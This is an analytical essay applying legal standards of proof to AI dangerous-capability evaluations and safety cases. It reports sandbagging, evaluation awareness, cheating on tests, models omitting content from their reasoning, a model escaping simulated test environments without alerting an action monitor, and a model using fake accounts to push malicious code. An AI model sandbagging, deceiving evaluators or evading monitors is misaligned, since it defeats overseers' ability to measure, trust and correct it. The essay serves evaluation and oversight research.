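DNA evidence comes with a statistic, the chance that a random, unrelated person would match the sample. Usually the police already suspect someone for other reasons, and the match confirms their suspicion. The hard case is the *cold hit*, in which police search a database and find a match with someone who has no other known link to the crime. Martin Smith cites convictions in Tennessee, Ohio and California that rested on a cold hit and little or nothing else.

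In the California case *People v. Puckett*, police investigating a 1972 murder searched about 338,000 DNA profiles and found one match. The sample had degraded, and the chance that a random person would match was about 1 in 1.1 million. Suppose that any of five million men could have committed the murder and that nothing else distinguished them. Four or five innocent men would match on average, so the probability that a matching man was guilty would be about 18 percent. (John Puckett had earlier convictions for sexual assault, which made him more likely to be guilty than a random man.) With a full modern profile that one person in a billion shares, the same calculation gives 99.5 percent.

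Enoch and colleagues can accept a cold-hit DNA match, one found by searching a database. If the defendant had not committed the crime, his DNA probably would not have been at the scene, and the incentive to obey the law survives because criminals can rarely know in advance whose profile will match. Martin Smith's standard would block a conviction on a cold hit alone, however rare the profile, because an innocent person can match by chance, and chance needs no further explanation. He leaves open whether this result counts against the convictions or against his standard. When the chance of a random match is one in a billion, it seems to count against the standard, which would still allow a conviction on testimony much more likely to be mistaken.

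Sceptics can fairly say that courts already accept statistics when they convict on DNA evidence. But those courts can still consistently refuse to convict a prisoner just because he was in the yard. An innocent person has a one in a billion chance of matching the DNA sample, whereas the innocent prisoner was certain to be in the yard. In this respect, a DNA match is more like testimony from a very good witness with a known error rate than like evidence of market share.

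The error rate has to be right, though. Tribe describes a Swedish driver accused of overstaying in a one-hour parking space. An officer had noted where the air valves on two of his tyres were pointing, and more than an hour later they were pointing the same way. The driver said he had left and come back. The court put the chance of a valve returning to the same position at 1 in 12 for each wheel, or 1 in 144 for both, and decided that this left a reasonable doubt. It added that four matching wheels would have been enough to convict, at 1 in 20,736. But if a car's wheels turn together, the chance for four wheels is the same as for one, 1 in 12.

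## Do the objections to statistical evidence apply to evaluation results?

Evaluation scores are rarely the kind of statistic that courts distrust, which describes a group but is used to prove something about one member. An example is using the Blue Bus Company's share of the buses in a town to prove that one of its buses hit a car. If a model breaks into 12 of 300 practice servers, that figure comes from testing the model itself. Some of the evidence that developers and lawmakers use is open to the same objection, though, because it describes a whole class of models. And even a test of the right model is of little use if a dangerous model would have got the same result as a harmless one.

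### From the class to the model

This table runs from the evidence that is least specific to a model to the evidence that is most specific.

| Evidence | What it describes | Would it look different if this model had the dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | All models of that scale | Hardly |
| Record of earlier models | The developer's previous models | No |
| Pretraining loss | This model, partway through training | Not if it learned the skill later |
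| General capability index | This model, on other tasks | Probably a little |
| Agent task or uplift trial | This model, on the harmful task or a close imitation | Yes, if the test draws out its full ability |

The first two rows are the closest counterparts to market share. The computing power used to train a model and the record of its predecessors would be the same whether or not that model was highly skilled at hacking.

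Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. (He is not the John Kaplan of Kaplan's rule.) Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

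A general capability index measures the finished model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one that Anthropic used when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a single scale of difficulty, so analysts can estimate a model's overall score from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on. A model that is bad at everything else is probably bad at designing pathogens too. But analysts can't tell from a high score whether a model has the particular skills needed to design one. They need an agent task or an uplift trial to find that out.

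Developers often mix the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August risk report bases its conclusion about hidden misalignment partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. It concedes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Any argument from earlier models has this weakness, since developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old ones couldn't.

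### Training compute as a proxy

California's SB 53 uses class-based evidence to decide which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Whatever a model can do, the law's duties for frontier models don't apply if its training compute is below that threshold.

According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes him as writing that many used "considerably less", and adds that his figure also covers the later stages of training, so it can be compared with the law's figure. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

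A model's compute can be fair evidence that it is dangerous but poor evidence that it is safe, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 40 percent of the models with a certain dangerous hacking skill used more than 10^26 operations, compared with 5 percent of the models without it. For a model above that line, the likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a 50 percent probability that it has the skill to 89 percent. For a model below the line, the ratio is 60/95, or 0.63, which lowers the probability only from 50 to 39 percent, too little to justify clearing the model.

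A large training run doesn't guarantee a capable model either. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was very large. But Josh You of the research group Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computing power to get the same result as in 2019. They measured this on relatively easy benchmarks with a ten-millionth of the computing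 power in California's threshold, so the figure for frontier models could be quite different.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models if used alone, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10^25, the figure the EU's AI Act already uses. The lower threshold would cover more dangerous models and more harmless ones, and we could still infer very little about any particular model from it.

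A crude compute threshold is acceptable if it only decides which models need a closer look. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and the figure is hard to dispute. Class-based evidence becomes a problem when someone offers it in place of a test. In the Blue Bus case, part of the objection was that better evidence was probably available. That objection is stronger for AI models, because a developer can run its model again, whereas Betty Smith couldn't rerun the accident. If the developer argues only from compute or from the good record of its earlier models, a regulator can reasonably ask why it didn't do the test.

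### What fairness the developer is owed

The objections based on fairness mostly do not apply to evaluation results. In the prison yard case, people worry that a court relying on the statistics would be certain to convict the innocent man in the shed. Evaluators want to know what a model could do or help people do in future, rather than whether it is guilty of a past act, and a developer that withholds a model isn't blaming it for what other models did. The objection that statistics ignore a person's freedom to act differently does not obviously apply either.

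The developer still loses money if a regulator restricts a harmless model, and can fairly ask for a chance to show that its model is an exception. Suppose a rule restricted every model above 10^26 operations. A developer that had carefully removed dangerous biology from its training data would gain nothing from that work, just as a ticket doesn't protect John if the court convicts him on the stadium crowd figure alone. This argument is about incentives, so it applies even though nobody is accused of anything. It also counts against clearing models by class. If the good record of a company's earlier models were enough to clear the next one, the company would have little reason to test it.

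Developers can also object to a rule that treats equally dangerous models differently. If one company needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach a level of skill that another reaches with 5 × 10^25, California's threshold covers only the first company's model. McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers this reasonable.

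Model-specific tests can be unfair to developers too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A model can seem to complete a difficult task when it has really exploited a flaw in the task or the environment. Before declaring such a model dangerous, evaluators owe the developer a look at how the model got its answer. (Sometimes the cheating will itself be worrying, as it was at Hugging Face, but it is evidence of a different capability.)

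### Would a capable model have scored differently?

The objection based on sensitivity still applies to evaluation results. If a capable model would have produced the same clean result as an incapable one, the result is no better as evidence than market share, even if evaluators spent months testing the exact model in question.

Weak elicitation is one way this can happen. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a kind of software flaw, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Another group, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works. The model then exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

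Repeating the first test 10,000 times would have given a precise estimate of 5 percent, but the estimate would still have been wrong because every run would have had the same error in its set-up. An evaluator who had decided in advance that 50 percent would be dangerous would have confidently cleared the model.

Finding a model's best performance is difficult partly because it can be expensive. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes models that keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, even far beyond the most they used on any one task in training. Tillman thinks this makes dangerous capability evaluations much harder. If a model fails with a budget of $100 per task, a government with $100,000 per task might get a different result. A graph of the score against the budget would help. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the evaluators can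 afford, a failure at that budget is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

How much this matters depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators only need to be better at drawing out a model's abilities than the people they are worried about, which is realistic if those people are amateurs but much less so if they work for states. Evaluators can also use versions without safety training, which outsiders normally can't get. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. If the threat is a model acting on its own for bad ends, evaluators need to know what it can do when it is trying, and humans may be unable to elicit that level of performance.

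Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance, is a worse form of the same problem. Bad scaffolding hurts all models to some extent, so evaluators may notice oddly low scores, but a sandbagging model could fail only the questions that matter. To do this, it would need to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and hide the attempt. Recent measurements mostly concern whether models can recognise tests and hide deliberate underperformance.

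### Why awareness is not proof of underperformance

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AISI in December 2026, reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, whereas a capability evaluation tests what it can do.

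The figure doesn't show that the model underperformed. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and one that does believe it may try harder, as most students do. It would also help to know how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If it wonders about being tested in 90 percent of real tasks too, its behaviour in tests may be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

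Anthropic has come closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects a model's behavior. Its investigators looked at the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and an AI judge scored how far this awareness had shaped what the model did. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so the model might have been either more careful than usual in those transcripts or less careful.

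In one small experiment, a model behaved more honestly when told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured honesty rather than capability, and a model that hides bad behaviour from testers might still show them all its skills. But the change between versions illustrates why the record of earlier models is an unreliable guide to later ones. Only four days before, peralice had published a post saying that models often keep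 cheating when it is obvious that they are being tested.

Evaluators could run the same comparison on a dangerous capability, with and without the extra line telling the model it is being tested. A large drop in the score when the line is added would be a clear warning. No drop would be less informative than it seems, because the line adds little if the model already suspects a test nearly every time.

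A good evaluation result can have two explanations with opposite implications. In one of AISI's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. If the two organisations with the best access to the evidence can't agree, a regulator who sees only the scores is unlikely to work out which explanation is right.

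Evaluators used to have a fairly good check on all this, which was to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A model that planned to fail might say so. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December article, find that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the measurements:

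- GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models are better than older ones at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from the weakest simulated test environment, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that could see only its actions. For earlier models the figure was under 15 percent. (Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, which the 45 percent leaves out.)

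The absence of a written plan to fail is therefore weaker evidence of honest effort than it was a year or two ago, though none of this shows that a model has hidden a dangerous capability in an evaluation.

### The limit on clean results

These problems put a limit on what testing can show, and the limit is easy to calculate. Let h be the probability that a capable model would come through every test with a clean result, because of weak elicitation, sandbagging or anything else that affects all the trials alike. Otherwise the tests work, and a capable model succeeds on each trial with probability q. The chance that a capable model gives n clean trials in a row is then:

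h + (1 − h) × (1 − q)^n

More trials shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. If an incapable model always gives a clean result, the likelihood ratio can't fall below h, and the odds of danger can't fall below h times the prior odds. If h is 0.1 and the prior odds are even, the final odds are at least 1 to 10, a probability of about 9.1 percent.

This table assumes even odds and a q of 10 percent:

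| Clean trials | Probability of danger if the tests certainly work (h = 0) | Probability of danger if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 29% |
| 30 | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

The first 30 trials are well worth running in either case. After 100 trials, an evaluator who ignores h would report that the model is almost certainly safe, but the true probability of danger is still one in eleven.

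The limit exists because a single cause can invalidate every trial. If capable models went undetected in 10 percent of trials, for unrelated reasons each time, two trials that detected nothing would lower the probability of danger to about 1 percent. But a model that has learned to fail virology questions will fail the second set for the same reason as the first.

A 9.1 percent chance of danger means a 91 percent chance of safety, which just meets the criminal standard as judges usually quantify it. That is too low for anyone with a high cost ratio. Under John Kaplan's rule, the tests can justify clearance only if h is less than 1 / (L × prior odds).

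| Value of h | Lowest probability of danger from a 50% prior | From a 10% prior | Clearance possible from a 50% prior only if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.3% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 1.1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.11% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

If someone starts from even odds and thinks a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, they therefore have to get h below 1 percent before the number of trials matters much. The earlier calculation that they need several hundred clean trials is right only if h is close to zero.

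### How to make the limit lower

Since more of the same testing doesn't reduce h, evaluators have to change the kind of test. One of the more promising changes is to train the model further on the dangerous task. Rewarding a model for correct answers makes it harder for the model to keep giving wrong ones, but it also improves an honest model that only needed practice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that this might work where people can supply training examples, such as known software flaws. Further training won't reveal a skill that no human has, because nobody can write the examples.

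A positive control helps measure h as well as reduce it, if the control can fail for the same reasons as the model under test. An ordinary control, which performs as well as it can, doesn't show whether an evaluation would detect sandbagging. Researchers can instead train a capable model to hide its skill and see whether colleagues who don't know which model is which can identify that model. In 2025, AISI used an auditing game to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging. However, a model trained to hide a skill may be easier or harder to catch than one that started doing so by itself.

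Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. One technique, steering, changes a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic used it in tests of Mythos Preview. If evaluators can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and its score on a hacking task stays the same, sandbagging becomes a less likely explanation for a low score. This depends on finding the right part of the model, and if evaluators get that wrong, the result will seem like stronger evidence than it is.

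Class-based evidence can also give evaluators grounds for suspicion. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways to predict how well models will perform as agents, some based directly on compute or release date and others on an intermediate measure of general ability. If a model does far worse on a dangerous task than such a forecast suggests, the evaluators should find out why before they clear it. The explanation might be innocent, for example if the developer removed the relevant material from the training data. A model that scores as expected hasn't been shown to be safe, but there is less reason to suspect that the score understates its ability.

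Ideally, evaluators would estimate h by counting how often their methods had missed a capability that a model later turned out to have. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, they would need to test 29 capable models without a miss to be 95 percent confident that h is below 10 percent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 percent. There have not been 299 frontier models with any one dangerous capability, and the older ones were worse at recognising tests. For now, anyone who puts h at 1 percent is mostly relying on judgement, and it would be better to state the figure openly so that others can dispute it.

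## How should separate pieces of evidence be combined into one verdict?

Suppose a developer wants to clear a model that failed every hacking task its evaluators set. Those failures show that the model is safe only if four other things are true:

1. The evaluators identified the serious ways in which someone could do harm with the model.
2. The tasks measure the abilities that those attacks require.
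3. Elicitation was good enough to show what the model can do.
4. The result will still hold after release, when users may have better tools.

If four independent premises are each 95 percent likely to be true, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. For that probability to reach 95 percent, each premise would have to be about 98.7 percent likely.

| Probability of each premise | Probability that all four are true | Highest standard that the whole argument meets |
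|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32% | None |
| 90% | 66% | Preponderance |
| 95% | 81% | Clear and convincing |
| 98.7% | 95% | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| 99.75% | 99% | Beyond reasonable doubt, and enough for a cost ratio of 100 |

A developer can therefore prove every premise beyond reasonable doubt and still fall short of that standard for the argument as a whole.

### The conjunction problem in court

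L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised the rodeo example, argued in the same book that this arithmetic doesn't fit how courts decide cases. Lawyers call the difficulty the conjunction problem. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, illustrates it with a car accident. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant drove negligently, that this caused the crash, and that the crash injured her neck. If these elements are independent and each is 60 percent likely, her whole claim is only 22 percent likely to be true. On a common reading of jury instructions, she still wins because each element meets the preponderance standard.

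Cohen responded by giving up ordinary probability and treating a claim as only as well proved as its weakest part. Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, think the problem is rarer than it looks, because the elements of most claims depend on one another. If the defendant was driving negligently, his negligence probably caused the crash. Suppose negligence is 60 percent likely, causation is 90 percent likely given negligence, and the injury is 95 percent likely given both. The whole claim is then about 51 percent likely, so the plaintiff narrowly succeeds. They also suggest jurors could first ask whether the whole claim is more likely than not, and look at the elements only as a check.

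Evaluators should apply the standard of proof to the whole argument, because a release is a decision about the whole model. Unlike courts, they have no jury instructions to reconcile with the way probabilities combine.

### When the premises are connected

The premises of a safety argument are often connected too. If the same virologists list the threats and write the test questions, a route to harm that they overlook will be missing from both. The premises then tend to fail together, so the probability that all of them are true is higher than 81 percent. But it can't be higher than the probability of the weakest premise. With four premises at 95 percent, it lies somewhere between 80 and 95 percent, however they are connected.

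Dependence between arguments weakens a safety case when one argument is meant to back up another. Suppose a developer has two arguments, each 90 percent likely to be sound, and either would be enough to show that a model is safe. One is that the model lacks the dangerous skill, and the other is that its safeguards would stop anyone from using it. If the arguments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. If the safeguards argument has a 50 percent chance of being wrong when the model does have the skill, perhaps because more capable models are harder to monitor, the chance that both are wrong rises to 5 percent.

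A safety argument can have a false premise and still reach a true conclusion. For example, a model may be harmless even if its evaluators overlooked a threat. If an argument has four independent premises, each 95 percent likely to be true, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is false. If half of the models whose arguments have a false premise are dangerous, the probability that this model is dangerous is about 9 percent. If a tenth are, it is about 2 percent. Kaplan's rule uses this probability of danger.

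### Comparing explanations

Some legal scholars think that courts don't, and shouldn't, use a probability threshold. Under the theory of relative plausibility, jurors compare the two sides' explanations and choose the better one, judging each as a whole by things like its coherence and how much of the evidence it accounts for. Pardo and Allen (2007), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, hold that explanation is more fundamental than probability but the two approaches are not rivals. Under relative plausibility, a civil plaintiff whose account is 40 percent likely should beat a defendant whose account is 20 percent likely, even though neither reaches 50 percent.

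A capability verdict shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a model does badly on a set of virology tasks, and the evaluators consider four explanations:

- The model lacks the skill (40 percent).
- It has the skill, but poor prompting hid it (25 percent).
- It has the skill and deliberately underperformed (20 percent).
- It has the skill, but the graders missed its correct answers (15 percent).

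If the evaluators compare the explanations one at a time, the best one is that the model lacks the skill, even though the model is 60 percent likely to have it. If they instead combine the three explanations in which the model has the skill, the combined explanation becomes the best one. The verdict therefore depends on how they group the explanations, and the evidence doesn't determine which grouping is right.

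Schwartz and Sober complain that the theory is ambiguous on this point. "Twice as likely" is a statement about probability, and if two competing explanations cover every possibility, the more plausible one is always more than 50 percent likely. If plausibility is something other than probability, the theory's defenders need to say whether two claims together can be more plausible than either one alone. Until they do, nobody can tell whether the theory avoids the conjunction problem.

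Jellema (2021) raises a similar doubt about criminal trials. The best available explanation of a woman's death may be that her husband killed her, but that may not be enough to prove he did. Tuzet (2019), in *Abduction, IBE and standards of proof*, argues that jurors must also ask whether the best explanation meets the relevant standard. This is sensible, but requiring the explanation to meet a standard brings back the threshold.

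The theory is more useful for planning an investigation. Evaluators can list the rival explanations of a low score and test each one by improving the prompts, looking for sandbagging, or rechecking the grading. An evaluator who starts by assigning a probability may never think to recheck the grading.

### Comparing likelihoods

Cheng keeps probabilities but drops the 50 percent threshold. The jury compares the plaintiff's story with each alternative separately, and she wins if hers is more probable than every one of them. If two independent elements each have a probability of 60 percent, her story has a probability of 36 percent. The alternatives are that only the first element is false (24 percent), that only the second is false (24 percent), or that both are false (16 percent). She wins because her story is more probable than any single alternative, even though the alternatives add up to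 64 percent.

The same rule would clear a model on very weak evidence. If the four premises of a safety argument were each 60 percent likely, the probability that all were true would be 13 percent. The most probable alternatives, in each of which one particular premise is false and the other three are true, would have a probability of about 9 percent each. The developer would win despite an 87 percent chance that at least one premise was false. A release decision has to add the alternatives together, even if a court may want a single account of what happened, because a dangerous model does the same harm whichever premise was false.

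Cheng also assumes that a civil trial should start with the two sides' stories equally probable. The jury then only has to compare how probable the evidence would be under each story, using the same likelihood ratio applied earlier to test results. This explains why courts reject the bus company's market share as proof. Its ratio is about 1 because the market share would be about equally probable under either story.

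Multiplying likelihood ratios is a good way to combine separate test results. Suppose a model fails a set of agent tasks, an uplift trial finds no effect, and expert red-teamers get nothing useful from the model. If these results are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and they are independent, the combined ratio is 0.05. Even odds of danger then fall to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. But if all three teams used the same badly configured model, the results are not independent, and multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence of safety.

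The assumption of equal starting odds is harder to accept. Suppose a small, old model has a 1 percent chance of being able to design a pathogen, and it gets a borderline positive result that is 2.7 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The chance rises only to about 3 percent, yet the rule judges the model dangerous because the ratio is above one. Cheng concedes that the method neglects base rates and presents it mainly as a description of what courts do. His general formula allows one kind of error to be treated as worse than the other. If missing a dangerous model is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the safe story would have to be 100 times as probable as the dangerous one to be accepted.

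Clermont (2018), in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, offers a third approach, in which jurors start with no belief either way and leave some belief uncommitted when the evidence is incomplete. An evaluator might report 60 percent belief that a model is safe, 5 percent that it is dangerous and 35 percent uncommitted. The uncommitted part shows how much evidence is missing, much like Keynes's idea of weight. The default rule is still needed to determine how to treat the uncommitted 35 percent.

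### Writing the argument down

Engineers in other dangerous industries deal with many connected premises by writing a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It has to state its scope, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. A list of test results is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why those results are enough. Anthropic similarly requires a "strong argument".

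In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort safety arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Dangerous capability evaluations mostly support the first type, the inability argument.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for hacking:

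1. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into conventional attacks and new kinds of attack.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists the easiest routes to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical person with no security expertise looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. The developer chooses tasks to stand in for the real attack. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string of text.
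4. Experiments or experts establish what score would matter, for example by showing how a cybersecurity apprentice performs.
5. Evaluators run the tasks, and the model has to score too low to lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level.
6. The developer argues that the low score reflects neither poor elicitation nor sandbagging.

Most of these steps depend on a further claim that the list is complete or the substitute is fair. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence for some of these claims but assume others, such as that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only reasons a score might be too low. They also record *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. For example, commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

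The scheme doesn't cover new kinds of attack, because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't thought of. The template relies instead on noticing such attacks after release and taking the model offline, which won't work for a model whose weights are public. Its treatment of sandbagging is also out of date. In 2024 it could rest on the judgement that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a developer now would need to produce evidence.

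The sources disagree about whether the main claim should contain a number. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective that keeps the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. Confirming that directly would take about 30 million years without such an event, by the rule of three. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable risk" unquantified because a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve.

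### How confident is the whole case?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They took one small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within one more. Barrett and colleagues gave these steps illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent, and also gave probabilities to four linking assumptions. Multiplying all seven gave about 20 percent confidence in the claim.

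They also tried a more cautious method, which adds up the probabilities that each component is false and subtracts the total from 100 percent. Here the total was more than 100 percent, so the method gave no confidence at all. They list independence among the method's assumptions, but the result is a valid lower limit whether or not the components are independent. By either method, 95 percent confidence in this one fragment would require about 99.3 percent confidence in each of its seven components, and a complete safety case has many more components.

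Multiplying probabilities also penalises developers for disclosing more of their assumptions. A developer that lists seven independent assumptions at 95 percent each gets a combined probability of about 70 percent, while a competitor that relies on the same seven but lists only four gets 81 percent. Barrett and colleagues note that the method they used, Assurance 2.0, lets assessors raise the figure by hand to allow for this, which makes the result more subjective. They propose using language models to simulate a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. Anyone could then repeat the exercise, but the estimates could still be wrong.

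The numbers are more useful for finding the weakest part of a case. In the seven-day example, improving detection from 60 to 90 percent would raise the total by half, while improving the update step from 90 to 99 percent would raise it by only a tenth.

Assurance 2.0 also has a check that needs no probabilities. If someone raises a defeater that the developer can't answer, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main one. This is close to Cohen's view that a claim becomes better proved as people rule out the ways it could be false. The check works only if somebody looks hard for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues want outside reviewers to argue against the developer, much as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer. They cite a review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

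### Assumptions that nobody stated

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations. It lists three for existing models, which correspond to the first three premises above: the evaluations cover every threat, the test tasks are valid, and elicitation is adequate. Predicting the abilities of future models requires seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough before a dangerous ability for evaluators to notice them.

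They think a developer might be able to justify the first three assumptions when the threat is human misuse. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that requires none of the skills tested.

Under their proposal, outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They say many of the assumptions can't yet be well justified, so a regulator that applied this rule today might have to stop much of the work on advanced models. The Supreme Court saw the same difficulty in *Addington*. The duty to publish the assumptions doesn't depend on such a strict standard, and it would remove the advantage of leaving some out.

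### What an outsider needs to see

Reviewers can't check a premise if the developer's report leaves out how the test worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts, is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The table lists the checklist's main requirements beside the four premises.

| Premise | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|
| The evaluators identified the threats | The threat that each test is relevant to |
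| The tests measure the right ability | A sample question and answer, the scoring method, human scores for comparison, and the results that would rule the capability in or out |
| Elicitation was adequate | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques |
| The result will hold after release | Predictions about performance in the near future |

Reports should also include the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores, what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. They should state how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release, since a rushed interpretation deserves less trust. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

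A reviewer would learn most about the tests and the elicitation from these disclosures, and much less about whether the list of threats is complete, because each entry describes a test that somebody thought to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also grades only the reporting of an evaluation, so a developer could get full marks for accurately describing a weak test.

### Paper safety

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn that safety cases for AI could become paper safety, because most of them begin when the model is finished. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument. A safety case for an AI model should likewise cover decisions made during training,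 such as how to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, and continue until the developer retires the model.

The comparison with engines is imperfect because engineers choose what an engine can do, whereas developers often discover what a model can do by testing it. An inability argument will therefore always depend heavily on tests. But evidence from training, such as a record of what the developer removed from the data, can support the test results because it can fail for different reasons.

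Feakins and colleagues point out that the cyber template gives no argument connecting its claim about new kinds of attack to the evidence. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. British defence authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to look carefully at the format, but somebody still has to argue that the system is dangerous.

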